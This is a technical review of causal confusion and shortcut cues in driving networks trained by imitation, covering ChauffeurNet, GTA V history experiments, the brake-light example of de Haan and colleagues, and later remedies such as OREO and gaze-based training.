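# Causal confusion and shortcut cues in driving networks trained by imitation

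## How driving networks learn from recordings and pick up wrong cues

Imitation learning means training a system to act as a recorded expert acted. The expert is usually a person whose car logged camera images, steering and braking, or, in simulation, a program with full knowledge of the scene. A neural network learns to turn sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake, or into a short planned path. Engineers call the learned function a policy and the car it drives the ego vehicle. The approach goes back at least to 1988, when Pomerleau's ALVINN network followed roads this way. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) report in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* that imitation still supplies most of the training for end-to-end systems, which use one network to go from raw sensor data to a driving decision.

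A recording contains the driver's actions but not the reasons for them. When a driver brakes for a child at the kerb, the image contains the child along with other things that tend to accompany braking. A shortcut cue is an input that predicts the driver's action in the recordings without causing it. When a network mistakes such a cue for a cause, researchers call the error causal confusion or causal misidentification.

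### Behavioural cloning and its loss

Behavioural cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. It treats driving as ordinary supervised learning: the recordings supply $N$ pairs of an observation $o_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$, and training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimise the average error

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big),$$

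where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\ell$ measures how far its output lies from the expert's action. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, used a typical version. Their observation was a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command (continue, straight, left or right), and $\ell$ was the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded steering angle.

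Nothing in the formula separates causes from correlates. Any input that helps to predict $a_i$ lowers $L$.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the everyday case of a car that should stop at a yellow light. The human driver watches the light and the pedestrians. But whatever the driver did a moment ago also predicts the present action almost perfectly, because people brake for seconds at a time. Suppose a one-minute recording at ten frames a second, 600 frames in all, with a single four-second stretch of braking. The rule "do what the driver did in the last frame" is wrong twice, once when the braking starts and once when it ends. A network that judges the light itself, and misreads it in one frame out of fifty, is wrong twelve times. On these made-up but unexceptional numbers the correlate gives the lower loss, and the two frames that it gets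 wrong are the only ones in which the driver decided anything. (A network that recovers the previous action and repeats it has what later papers call the copycat problem.)

Machine learning researchers usually hold some recordings back from training and measure the network's error on those. This catches a network that has memorised its training data, but not one that has learned to brake whenever the yellow brake light on the dashboard is lit. Human drivers in the held-out recordings also brake for seconds at a time, so the light still predicts braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) makes the general point that relying on a correlate does no visible damage as long as the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, because the correlation still holds. Testing on more recordings of the same kind therefore doesn't reveal the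 problem.

### What changes when the network drives

Once the network controls the car, the previous action is its own. A policy that repeats the previous action will keep cruising through a yellow light and the red one after it, or keep braking after it brakes once by mistake.

Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the recordings and those that the policy brings about when it drives. It affects cloned policies whether or not they rely on a shortcut. If a network steers slightly wide, its camera soon views the road from an angle that appears in no recording, and the network has no example of how to get back. Spencer and colleagues restate a known worst-case result on how fast mistakes can accumulate. If the policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, and every mistake stays isolated, the expected number of mistakes is $T\epsilon$. But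 one mistake can carry the car into an unfamiliar situation, where the policy may keep making mistakes for up to $T$ steps, which raises the bound to $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of one in a thousand over 600 steps, the two figures are 0.6 and 360. Real policies can do far better than the worst case, and Spencer and colleagues note that plain cloning often works well. They also argue that this feedback, in which mistakes lead to further mistakes, explains the failures that de Haan and colleagues described, and that a mistake about causes does not.

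An open-loop test compares a driving network's output with a recording and never lets the output move the car. A closed-loop test lets the network drive, in simulation or on the road, so its actions change what it sees next. Open-loop tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), they cannot measure accumulating error, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), adds that open-loop scores often penalise valid manoeuvres that differ from the expert's. Closed-loop tests have limits too, because their results also depend on the simulator's physics and on the controller that turns a planned path into steering.

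Driving models can plan turns well from recorded frames and still often fail when they have to drive them. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on ninety-degree turns. It first used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a recorded frame. On frames that contain turns, 86 to 95% of the models' plans succeeded under a strict rule. The same models then drove turns in three simulators built from real driving recordings. They passed only 9 to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule was more lenient.

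### How weakly offline error predicted driving

In a 2018 study, Codevilla and colleagues measured this gap. They trained 45 models for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, varying the amount of training data from 0.2 to 80 hours, as well as the camera set-up, network depth, loss and regularisation. The networks controlled only the steering, while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake. At several stages of each model's training, they computed its steering error on recorded drives and then had it attempt 25 trips to a goal, in a town and weather it had not seen in training.

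Among the better half of the models, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39 in absolute value. Two models had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. Codevilla and colleagues examined another pair with similar errors. One crashed in every trial, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way, while the other finished most of its trips. The two steering signals looked much alike when plotted over time, except for one large, brief error in a turn, which an average over thousands of frames hides.

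The largest gain in correlation came from changing the recordings rather than the error formula. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included stretches in which the researchers had disturbed the expert's control, and to 0.77 when they included two extra cameras angled to the sides. Both changes show the network views from off the expert's path. With the single front camera, the best alternative to squared error, which only checks whether the predicted steering is left, straight or right, reached 0.65. Weighting errors by speed did no better than plain absolute error.

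The 2018 tests were simple by later standards. They used two small towns, tested only steering, and had one main measure of success. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, revisited the question with 82 variants of a stronger CARLA model on longer routes through several towns. They scored the driving by route completion, with deductions for collisions and traffic offences. The left-straight-right measure, which had been the best in 2018, had a correlation of only 0.22 with this driving score. The best existing measure reached about 0.61, and a new one that gives more weight to errors in frames where the network is uncertain reached 0.69. These results call for some caution because part of the variation among the 82 variants came from randomly switching off 10 to 30% of a network's units while it ran, which nobody would do in a deployed network.

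Other evidence is more favourable to open-loop scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores and found that NAVSIM's composite score ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as a closed-loop CARLA benchmark did (a rank correlation of 0.90). The composite score counts collisions, leaving the road and progress instead of distance from the human path. Distance alone was a much worse predictor of closed-loop results. In a separate comparison of seven systems, the one with the smallest distance error had the second-lowest driving score. But eight systems is a small sample, and the turns that Gao and colleagues tested show how much a good composite score can leave out. Open-loop scores are probably most useful for ruling networks out, since a network that does badly on recordings is unlikely to drive well, while a good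 score is only weak evidence that it will.

These correlations show that a network can match the recordings closely and still drive badly, so a shortcut can go unnoticed. They don't establish that shortcut cues caused the gap.

### Ways to look for a cue

Researchers have a handful of methods for finding out what a network relies on.

Many driving networks contain attention layers, which use computed weights to combine information from different parts of the scene. An attention map shows these weights on the image or the list of nearby vehicles. A saliency map estimates how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. Either map can suggest a cue the network may be relying on, but a large attention weight on a parked van doesn't prove that the plan depends on the van, since later layers may discard that information.

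A probe is a small model trained to read one quantity, such as the car's speed, from the network's internal features. If the probe can do this, the features contain that information, but the driving output may not depend on it.

Input ablation removes or changes one input or one element of the scene, holds the rest fixed and compares the outputs. It gives the most direct evidence that a network uses that input or element. Gao and colleagues, for example, shifted the navigation route given to a network and measured how far its plan moved with it. The method's weakness is that an edited scene may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone can change the output.

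The remaining method is to let the network drive, preferably next to a version of itself without the suspected cue, on the same routes.

The claim that a network drives on a shortcut has three parts: the cue is enough to score well, the network uses it, and using it makes the car drive worse. These methods don't all test the same part.

Researchers can test whether a cue is enough to imitate the expert by measuring how well the cue alone predicts the expert's actions, without examining the trained network. In the yellow-light example, the previous action correctly predicts 598 of 600 frames, so it is enough. But this doesn't show that a network relies on the previous action, because a network that also receives the camera image could reach a similar score by using the traffic light. De Haan and colleagues trained matched policies on simple control tasks and video games, with and without the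 previous action as an input, and all of them reached near-zero error on held-out data. Held-out error therefore could not be used to tell which inputs a policy relied on.

The recordings alone do not determine which cues a network will learn. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) described the inertia problem, in which cloned cars stop and then do not restart. They also found that networks trained on identical data drove noticeably better or worse depending on their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Finding out whether a particular network uses a cue therefore requires changing its inputs or examining its internals.

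A network that uses a cue isn't necessarily harmed by it, either. Spencer and colleagues point out that smooth control often requires some dependence on past actions. For example, a car that began braking a tenth of a second ago should usually keep braking. To show harm, somebody has to let the car drive and compare the results.

Bad driving also doesn't prove that a network has learned a shortcut. Huang and colleagues name causal confusion as the most significant factor in poor closed-loop performance, but the failed turns that Gao and colleagues examined are a reason to require more evidence than the failure itself. Rotating the car by four degrees at the entry to a junction made three of their models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Rotating each plan by the car's heading error, usually less than two degrees, corrected about half of the failed turns.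 These models could plan a turn from the human driver's position but corrected too little from their own. Gao and colleagues don't establish what in the networks causes this, and a shortcut cue is only one possible cause.

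## Past positions as an input in ChauffeurNet and a GTA V driving network

The car's own recent path was one of the first inputs researchers suspected of giving a cloned network a shortcut. The path shows how fast the car is moving and whether it is turning, which a driver needs to know. In a recording, it also shows what the human driver had already started to do.

### An early warning from an off-road robot

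In the winter of 2003–04, a small team trained a network to steer a 50-centimetre model truck around obstacles in parks, backyards and construction sites. A person drove the truck by remote control while a computer recorded the steering angle and the images from two forward-facing cameras. The network learned from 95,000 pairs of images. Its input was one pair at a time, with no information from earlier pairs.

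Muller, Ben and colleagues (2005), in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, explain why they left earlier frames out of the network's input. Several frames would have made nearby obstacles easier to pick out, because the view changes as the truck moves. But people steer smoothly, with long stable stretches, so the current rate of turn is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle, and a network can easily work out that rate from successive frames. They concluded that a network trained on several frames would output whatever turn the truck was already making, and that the truck would drive in circles.

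This was a prediction, and the paper does not describe training or driving a multi-frame network. The project's technical report, Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), says the team had planned to use two consecutive frames but dropped the idea because a good approximation of the right answer would be hidden in the input. De Haan and colleagues later cited the robot paper as one of three works that observed history making imitation worse, but the team had only argued that it would.

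The decision probably hurt the robot's driving little. In another experiment, Net-Scale Technologies tested a network with one camera instead of two, which removed the depth information that two cameras provide. This network matched the human's choice of left, straight or right in 62.8% of test frames, compared with 64.2% for the two-camera network, although the team could construct situations in which only the two-camera network avoided the obstacle.

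### The trail of dots in ChauffeurNet

ChauffeurNet (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) is a planning network from Waymo, the self-driving car company, trained on about 26 million examples, or some 60 days of continuous driving. The network takes top-down pictures as input instead of camera images. A separate perception system finds the objects around the car, and software draws them into these pictures, each covering 80 by 80 metres. One picture shows the road map, and others show traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route, the car's current outline and the other road users over the past second. The last picture shows the car's own positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of dots. From these pictures the network predicts the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a controller turns them into steering and braking.

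The software samples the trail at fixed intervals, so the spacing of the dots shows the car's speed. At 10 metres per second, dots sampled every 0.2 seconds are 2 metres apart. If the driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the spacing shrinks to 1.4 metres after one second, so narrowing gaps mean that the driver is braking.

Bansal and colleagues use a stop sign to illustrate the same danger as at the yellow light. In almost every recorded frame of a car slowing for the sign, the trail of past positions already shows it slowing, so a network can predict the car's next positions well by extending the trail. When the network itself drives up to the sign at a steady speed, the dots in the trail are evenly spaced, so it predicts the same speed and the car never stops.

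ChauffeurNet's remedy is past motion dropout, which erases the trail of past positions in half of the training examples and leaves only the car's current position. In those examples the network has no earlier motion to extend, so it can lower its error only by finding the reason for the driver's next move elsewhere in the scene. The other half of the examples keep the trail, and the network also receives it when driving. Each simulated test starts by replaying enough of the recording to fill the trail's eight seconds.

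A good reason not to remove the trail altogether is that none of the other pictures gives the car's current speed. In one example with the trail erased, the network's prediction for the next position spread out along the direction of travel, as one would expect if it could not determine the car's speed.

Dropout doesn't strictly rule out the shortcut, either. The network can detect whether the trail of past positions is there, so it could in principle extend the trail when it's present and use the rest of the scene when it's missing. Both cases share the same weights, which probably makes this less likely, but only a test could show whether the network does it.

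### What the ChauffeurNet tests measured

The ChauffeurNet paper does not include the natural test of past motion dropout, a comparison between a version trained with it and one trained without it. Bansal and colleagues tested five versions, M0 to M4, and even the simplest, M0, combines behavioural cloning with past motion dropout. M1 adds examples in which they artificially displaced the car and drew a smooth path back to its original route. M2 adds further training losses, including penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. M3 and M4 also put less emphasis on imitation, M3 by halving its weight and M4 by ignoring it in a random half of the examples.

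All five versions did well in simple simulated situations, including 20 scenarios that required stopping for a stop sign. The paper therefore doesn't report any network driving through a stop sign because its past positions showed no braking. Waymo's engineers may have seen this happen during development, but the published evidence supports only the explanation and the remedy. De Haan and colleagues write that the Waymo team observed symptoms of causal confusion, but the reported tests don't show them.

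The versions differed in harder situations. In 20 scenarios with a car parked at the roadside, M4 collided in 10%, while the other versions collided about half the time. In another 20, the car approached a curve while off the centre of its lane. M4 recovered in all of them and M0 in none.

In the open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, however, M0's planned positions were closer to the human driver's than M4's were, so the worse driver got the better open-loop score. This result isn't evidence about past positions, because M0 and M4 received the same trail and the same dropout. They differed in the displaced examples, the added losses and the weight on imitation.

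Bansal and colleagues also ran input ablation tests to check whether M4 responded to the causes of the driver's behaviour. They simulated 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign drawn on the map, and another 20 with and without other vehicles. M4 behaved correctly in all of them.

These results rule out the crudest form of the shortcut in M4, because a network that stopped only after it had begun to slow down would have driven past the stop signs. The tests never altered the trail, so they do not show how much M4 still relied on it, for instance in deciding how hard to brake. A more direct test would have been to draw a slowing trail on a road with no stop sign and see whether the car braked. The tests also do not show whether the dropout caused M4's success, because there was no network without it to compare.

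### Driving with and without history in GTA V

*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) compared driving networks with and without past positions as an input. The experiments used Grand Theft Auto V, a video game with near-photorealistic streets, and the game's navigation system served as the expert. Each network received the front camera image and a top-down picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, which other networks had reconstructed from that image. It chose one of nine actions: left, straight or right, each combined with fast, slow or stop. In some variants, the top-down picture also showed the car's own past positions.

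The training set had 2.5 million frames. Every 30 seconds the researchers briefly disturbed the expert's control. They deleted the disturbed frames but kept the recovery, so the data included at least some examples of getting back on course.

For the open-loop test, Wang and colleagues computed a score on held-out recordings. They call it perplexity, but by their description it is the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions,

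$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid o_i),$$

where $p_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the expert's action $a_i$ after observation $o_i$. Lower is better. The score was 0.989 without history and 0.834 with it. With natural logarithms, this means that the network typically gave the expert's action a probability of about 37% without history and 43% with it (as a geometric mean).

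The researchers then let the networks drive at eight locations that were not in the training data, two on highways and six at urban intersections, with ten runs of about ten game minutes at each. If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over, and they counted an intervention. They tried the top-down picture both with the direction of travel at the top and with north at the top.

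| Top-down picture | Past positions | Held-out score (lower is better) | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel up | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Direction of travel up | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

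In both views, the network with history predicted the expert's driving more accurately than the network without it, but drove worse. It went about half as far between interventions, and its collision rate was about twice as high in one view and more than two and a half times as high in the other.

The absolute numbers are harder to trust. The paper gives no unit for distance. If the unit is metres, one intervention every 268.95 metres would be 0.37 per 100 metres, but the table lists 1.30. How the researchers averaged over runs might explain the difference, because a run that gets stuck early covers little distance and has a very high rate. The spreads are also wide, and for collisions they are nearly as large as the averages. The paper reports only one result for each variant, and Codevilla and colleagues found that random starting weights alone can change how well a cloned network drives.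 However, the agreement between the two views makes chance a less likely explanation.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding a coarse road map to the picture. Like history, the map shortened the distance between interventions, to 218.94 and 213.79 in the two views. In the view with the direction of travel at the top, it raised interventions to 2.99 per 100 metres, the same rate as with history. But the map also made the held-out score slightly worse, which suggests that an extra input can hurt driving without being a shortcut. Only history improved prediction while harming driving, as one would expect from a shortcut cue.

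The better held-out score is good evidence that the network used the past positions, and the driving results are evidence that including them made it drive worse. The reason is less certain. Wang and colleagues blamed behavioural cloning for overfitting to the expert's data, and expected history to be very useful to systems that plan ahead or learn by trial and error. De Haan and colleagues reprinted the two rows with the direction of travel at the top as strong evidence of causal misidentification. That reading fits the numbers, but so does distribution shift alone. Wobbles and hesitations in the network's own trail could upset its decisions even if it had never learned to extend the trail. Wang and colleagues did not describe what the cars with history did wrong. Such a description might have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

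### Later tests of removing history

*Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024) reports behaviour consistent with copying in a model that moves the vehicles in a traffic simulation. When the model received full past trajectories as input, the vehicles sped up or slowed down too much in closed loop, as they would if the model were extending their recent changes of speed. A second version, which had half of the past trajectories erased during training, much as in ChauffeurNet, did better on every measure. However, it also received no history when it ran, so the comparison doesn't show what erasing history in training achieves when the model still receives it at run time, as ChauffeurNet did.

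*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that history also improved a later planner's open-loop scores but made its driving worse. Removing history does not always help, though. In *GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving* (2024), past positions again improved the open-loop score, but the planner without them failed in turning scenes. In that paper, the input that mattered most for closed-loop success was a target speed for three seconds ahead.

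When one record of past motion is removed, a network can also rely on another that remains. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a paper on drone flight, cites ChauffeurNet's dropout as the precedent for one of its training methods. The drone's network had been copying the last velocity command sent to the drone. When the researchers withheld that command, the network relied on the drone's measured velocity instead.

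## The brake-light example and the experiments behind it

In the GTA V tests, an extra input improved prediction but made the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues explained this pattern causally, starting with an example that later papers repeat.

Two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. Model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only model B drives well on the road. Model A has learned to brake only when the lamp is lit, although braking causes the lamp to light.

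This example is an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues did not train either of the networks in it. Their experiments used simple control tasks and video games, where they added the previous action to the input as a stand-in for the brake light.

### Observing the lamp and switching it on

At each time $t$, the policy observes a list of quantities $X^t = [X_1^t, \dots, X_n^t]$ and the expert takes an action $A^t$. De Haan and colleagues call the quantities that influence the expert "causes" and the rest "nuisance variables". In the example, the pedestrian in front of the car is a cause and the brake light is a nuisance variable.

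A nuisance variable can still correlate with the expert's action, because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. De Haan and colleagues write this past as $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, the previous observation and action, and call it a confounder, meaning a common cause of both. If the driver was braking for a pedestrian a moment ago, the brake light is on, and the pedestrian is usually still there, so the driver is usually still braking.

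Causal inference distinguishes between observing a variable's value and setting it, and the notation for setting it is $do(\cdot)$. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference in *Causal Machine Learning* with a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. If a farmer looks up the days when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, those days come from particular seasons, and the season also affects the rain. If the farmer sets the sprinkler to ten minutes, the season no longer affects how long it runs.

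Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and ten pedestrians, each in front of the car for 20 frames. The driver brakes in exactly those 200 frames. The lamp in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame.

| Invented frame counts | Pedestrian ahead (driver brakes) | Road clear (driver does not brake) |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 190 | 10 |
| Lamp off | 10 | 790 |

In the recording, the lamp is an excellent predictor:

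$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{lit}) = \tfrac{190}{200} = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid \text{off}) = \tfrac{10}{800} = 0.0125.$$

Now suppose an engineer connects the lamp to a switch and flips it at random. The driver watches the road and ignores the lamp, so its state makes no difference:

$$P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{lit})) = P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{off})) = \tfrac{200}{1000} = 0.20.$$

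The rule "brake when the lamp is lit" agrees with the driver in 980 of the 1,000 frames. When a network drives by this rule, the lamp is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake and the lamp stays off. The car therefore doesn't brake for any of the ten pedestrians.

As in the yellow-light example, the network with the misleading cue can still have the lower validation loss. Suppose model B, which doesn't see the dashboard, misjudges whether there is a pedestrian in 50 of the 1,000 frames. Model A, which follows the lamp rule, makes only 20 errors. But if model B's errors are scattered, most of them delay or interrupt the braking by a frame, while model A's errors include the first frame of every encounter.

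De Haan and colleagues treat the change from recorded data to actual driving as an intervention on the observations $X^t$. A policy that is robust to any such change must reproduce $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$, the expert's response to observations set from outside. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this requires knowing which quantities cause the expert's actions.

### The previous action in five control tasks

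The experiments compared policies with and without the previous action as an input in MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. The experts were programs trained by trial and error.

In the "confounded" version of each task, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input. For MountainCar and Hopper, the action was an extra number in the input, and the learner wasn't told which number it was. For the Atari games, it was a small white digit in the lower left corner of the image. In the "original" version, they replaced the extra number with random noise and left the digit out of the game images. Both versions used the same network design and demonstrations. When the trained policy was playing, the added number or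 digit showed the policy's own last action.

All the policies had near-zero error on held-out data, but they performed differently when they acted. With more demonstrations, the original version approached the expert's score. The confounded version needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded policy had the lower validation loss but scored worse.

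This comparison is cleaner than the one in GTA V, because a trail of past positions also contains useful information about speed, while the digit contains only the previous action. But a network can read a printed digit much more easily than the slight change between two camera frames. The experiments therefore show that a policy can be misled by such a cue, but not how often ordinary driving footage contains one.

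### Finding the causes by letting policies act

The remedy is to first train one network that can act on any subset of the inputs, and then search for the best subset.

With $n$ factors in the observation, each may or may not be a cause, so there are $2^n$ possible answers. De Haan and colleagues write each answer as a causal graph $G$, a list of $n$ zeros and ones in which a one means "this factor influences the expert". The network computes

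$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]),$$

where $X \odot G$ sets every factor marked zero to zero. The network also receives $G$ itself, so it can tell a masked factor from one whose value happens to be zero. During training, the method draws a new random $G$ for each example and minimises the usual imitation error. The result is a single network with weights $\phi$ that contains a policy for every graph.

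The lamp example has four possible graphs, which include neither factor, only the lamp, only the pedestrian, or both. The graphs that include the lamp fit the recordings better, so the search must use other evidence.

One option is to let the policies act and look at their total reward:

1. Draw a graph $G$ at random.
2. Run the policy $\pi_G$ for a whole episode and record the return, the sum of its rewards.
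3. Fit a linear model that estimates how much each factor adds to the return.
4. Draw the next graph with a preference for factors that seem to help, and repeat.
5. At the end, keep the factors with positive weights.

The linear model keeps the search manageable. With 30 factors there are about a billion graphs, but the model needs only 30 weights and a constant. However, it treats each factor as helping or hurting independently of the others.

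The method can instead run a mixture of the policies, find the situations where they disagree most, and query the expert on what to do there. It then gives more weight to the graphs whose policies agree with the expert's answers. In the lamp example, it would query the expert on a frame with a pedestrian ahead and the lamp off.

Both options assume that each number in $X$ describes a separate factor, but individual pixels don't. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues therefore trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that, ideally, each vary with one feature of the scene. To test how much this separation matters, they mixed the numbers in MountainCar with a fixed random rotation. The average reward fell from −137 to −145 when they selected by return, and from −140 to −165 when they selected by expert queries.

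On MountainCar and Hopper, selection by return found the correct causes within tens of episodes and recovered most of the lost performance. GAIL, an existing method that trains a policy to make its runs resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to match that result on Hopper. Expert queries also found the correct causes in both tasks but recovered less of the lost performance. In the games, selection by return matched the score obtained without the digit in Pong and UpNDown and exceeded it in Enduro. The compressed images lowered all the scores somewhat. Expert queries did not help in the games.

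De Haan and colleagues also tested dropout as a version of ChauffeurNet's remedy. It helped on MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown, but less than their own method on the first two. This wasn't quite a fair test of ChauffeurNet's remedy, because they erased random subsets of all the factors, while ChauffeurNet erased only past positions.

For Pong, they showed what the method had found by compressing a frame, replacing every value marked as nuisance with a random one, and turning the result back into an image. The ball and paddles stayed in place, while the digit changed or became unreadable. When they instead picked the same number of values at random and replaced those, the ball and paddles changed too. The method had therefore marked the digit as a nuisance variable. This was possible only after policies had played the game, because the marking was based on the returns from those episodes.

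Recordings alone were not enough to identify the causes in MountainCar, either. A standard statistical test for causes checks whether a factor gives any information about the action beyond what $Z^t$, the previous observation and action, gives. Taken alone, the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the added previous action carried 0.654. Once $Z^t$ was known, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027. By this test, none of the three would count as a cause. In MountainCar the past fully determines the present state, so even a true cause adds no information.

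### Later tests on games and in CARLA

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) presents a remedy that doesn't require the policy to act during training, since that can be dangerous. The method, OREO, first trains a network to divide images into patches and give similar-looking patches the same code. In Pong, for example, the paddles get similar codes. While the policy trains, OREO randomly hides all the patches that share a code, so the policy can't depend on any one kind of object.

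They also found a shortcut in Pong that they had not added themselves. A policy trained on ordinary images played badly when they masked the scoreboard, while a policy trained without the scoreboard still played well when it was visible. Unfamiliar images alone would not easily explain this, because both policies were tested on images that differed from their training images and only the first played badly.

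The main experiment covered 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the image as a digit. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human play, plain cloning averaged 73.2 and OREO 105.6. Without the digit, the averages were 82.0 and 114.9. OREO's advantage was about 32 points with the digit and 33 without it, which suggests that most of the gain has little to do with the digit.

The digit did less harm than the earlier results suggest. Plain cloning scored lower with the digit in 18 of the 27 games, but higher in eight, including Enduro and UpNDown. In Pong the two scores were close, at 3.2 and 3.7 points. Park and colleagues used different experts than in the earlier experiments and gave the policy one frame at a time instead of two. They also had less success with the method of de Haan and colleagues, which they had to rebuild for the games because the public code covered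 only MountainCar. Without any episodes of play, the method averaged 71.7, slightly below plain cloning. With 100 episodes it improved a little, but it still scored below OREO in most of the six games they tried. They suspect that the compressed images did not separate the factors well enough.

Park and colleagues also tested OREO in CARLA, with 150 daytime demonstrations. Each task had 25 routes, and they averaged the success rate over four training runs. DropBlock, one of the methods they compared, hides random square regions of the network's feature maps.

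| Task in CARLA | Plain cloning | Dropout | DropBlock | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 75.0% | 82.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| One turn | 43.0% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Navigation | 16.9% | 30.4% | 21.7% | 35.7% |
| Navigation with moving obstacles | 18.0% | 26.0% | 19.0% | 30.0% |

OREO did best in every task, although in the last two its lead over ordinary dropout was smaller than the spread between training runs. But the paper describes adding the digit only for the Atari games. It mentions no action symbol in the CARLA images and doesn't identify a cue that the cloned drivers relied on. The driving results show that hiding objects during training helps a network trained on little data, and reduced causal confusion is only one possible reason.

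The expert's gaze is another source of information about causes. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's eye movements while they played games and drove. Their method maps where people looked in each image and penalizes the network when its strongest internal responses lie elsewhere. The network needs the gaze data only during training. The method assumes that nuisance variables don't attract the expert's gaze, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true.

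Their Atari results give stronger evidence that the digit does harm. With human demonstrations, adding the previous action lowered the score of plain cloning in all 15 games they tested, sometimes by more than half. People probably hold a button down longer than a trained program does, which would make the previous action a better predictor, but the paper doesn't test this explanation. In these games, the gaze penalty helped more when the digit was present, improving on cloning by an average of 27.1%, compared with 13.0% without it.

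For driving, they chose ten CARLA tasks that seemed especially likely to cause causal confusion and recorded 20 human demonstrations of each. They trained one network per method on all 200 demonstrations, using a single front camera. The gaze penalty improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. The paper's headline figure of 76% compares this improvement with that of the next best method. With only one network per method, some of the gain could be due to chance differences between training runs.

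The action indicator again appears only in the description of the Atari games, so neither paper tested the brake-light example in a driving scene. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem, where a network repeats the previous action.

### The dispute over the causal diagnosis

Spencer and colleagues accept that cloned policies learn to depend on previous actions, though they dispute that this is a causal error. A confounder causes trouble when it is hidden, but in de Haan and colleagues' experiments the policy observed everything the expert acted on. The distribution of the expert's action $A$ is therefore the same whether the full set of inputs $X$ is observed or set by intervention, $P(A \mid X) = P(A \mid do(X))$.

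In the brake-light example, the lamp is misleading only when considered without the pedestrian. The probability of braking when the lamp is lit drops from 0.95 to 0.20 if somebody operates the lamp with a switch, but the driver always brakes when a pedestrian is ahead, whatever the lamp shows. The recording contains 20 frames in which the lamp and the pedestrian disagree. With unlimited data of this kind and a sufficiently flexible network, cloning would learn to ignore the lamp.

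Spencer and colleagues therefore blame limited data or a network that cannot represent the expert's rule. Either one leaves some error, mostly in the few frames where the convenient feature is wrong. Feedback then makes those situations common. In the invented recording, 10 of 1,000 frames show a pedestrian ahead with the lamp off. A car that brakes only when the lamp is lit would be in that situation in 200 of 1,000 frames.

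This diagnosis leads to a different remedy, which doesn't try to identify causes. With a simulator, one can estimate how often the policy reaches each situation and weight the recorded examples accordingly:

$$\text{weight}(s) = \frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho(s)$ is how often the policy or the expert is in situation $s$. The ten crucial frames would each count 20 times, and the lamp rule's error would rise from 2% to 20%, its true error when driving. The method fails if the expert never visited the situation, because then there is no example to weight.

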